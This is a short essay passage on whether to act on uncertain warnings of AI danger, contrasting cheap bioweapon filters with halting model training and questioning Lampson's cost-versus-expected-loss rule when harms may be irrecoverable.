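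The case for acting on an uncertain prediction depends partly on what would be lost if the prediction were wrong. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons now need little extra computing, so they would waste little if the danger proved imaginary. Stopping the training of new models, as some employees want, would sacrifice far more if the warning were mistaken. Lampson's rule of comparing the price of protection with the expected loss would help with this choice if anyone could estimate the loss. The rule also assumes that people can recover afterwards, but they could not recover from the worst outcomes that Hubinger and Bengio fear.
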